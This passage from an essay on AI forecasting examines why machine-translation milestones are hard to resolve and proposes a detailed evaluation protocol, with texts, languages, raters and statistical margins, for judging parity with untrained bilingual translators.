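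The subtitled-films milestone doesn't include a human comparison or a required level of quality, so no ranking could settle whether it has been met. A system that translated only one sentence in three correctly would arguably have translated the speech.

For the newly discovered language, the comparator is clear, but if nobody speaks the language, no rater can check a translation against the source. Researchers could invent a language and keep it secret, so that its inventors could act as judges, but this would test only one language and one team of experts.

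The word "feasible" also creates a problem for all three. Respondents were to treat a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to achieve it within a year. A study can show that a system has done something, but a failed test can't show that no laboratory could have done it in a year. A ranking study could therefore show that the first milestone had been reached, but couldn't show that it hadn't.

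Forecasting sites avoid some of this by defining success in advance. Alexander describes two popular questions about when AI will reach roughly human ability, both on Metaculus, a site that scores people's predictions. To qualify, a system must pass named tests, such as the SAT or assembling a Lego set. He mentions no translation test, but a question about translation could be just as specific.

### A question that could be settled

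The milestone about untrained bilinguals could become the question "By the end of 2028, will a machine translate from English at least about as well as untrained bilinguals, in a study that follows these rules?"

| Part of the study | Rule |
|---|---|
| Texts | 600 documents of 100 to 300 words, first written in English after the system's release and drawn at random: 150 each from news, customer-service messages, patient leaflets and contracts |
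| Languages | Czech, Chinese and Arabic; the machine must pass in at least two |
| Machine | One public system, which the organisers name before anyone translates the texts |
| Human translators | For each language, 60 fluent bilinguals with no training or paid work in translation, who translate 10 documents each without machine help |
| Raters | For each language, 30 professional translators who see the source and compare 40 blind pairs each, so that two people judge every document |
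| Ties | Raters may call a tie, and ties stay in the total |
| Margin | The 90% interval for the net preference for the human must end below 10 points |
| Severe errors | The share of documents with an error that could seriously harm or mislead a reader may be at most 3 percentage points higher for the machine, at the upper end of a 90% interval |

The original milestone names Czech, Chinese and Arabic as difficult languages, and "two of three" replaces its phrase "most popular languages". The machine that wrote the safety notices would have failed the rule on severe errors. The intervals have to allow for differences between texts, raters and translators.

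The sample is large because of those differences. If they are about as big as in the earlier examples, a machine exactly as good as the bilinguals would meet the 10-point margin about 80% of the time in each language. If both sides made severe errors in 5% of documents, it would meet the other rule slightly less often. Its overall chance of passing in two languages would be about 70%, assuming the results are independent. A clearly better machine would nearly always pass.

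Läubli and colleagues recommend vetting human translations carefully before using them to judge a claim of parity. Here the organisers should not correct the bilinguals' mistakes, because those mistakes are part of the standard. But they should watch the bilinguals work, since a volunteer with a phone could otherwise submit a machine translation.

If nobody runs the study, the question should be void and not count as a "no". Otherwise forecasters would mostly be predicting whether someone will pay for it. A "no" from a completed study could mean either that the machine was worse or that the interval was too wide to tell, so the organisers should publish the interval along with the verdict. Replacing the 60 bilinguals with 60 professionals would turn the same design into a test of parity with professional translators.
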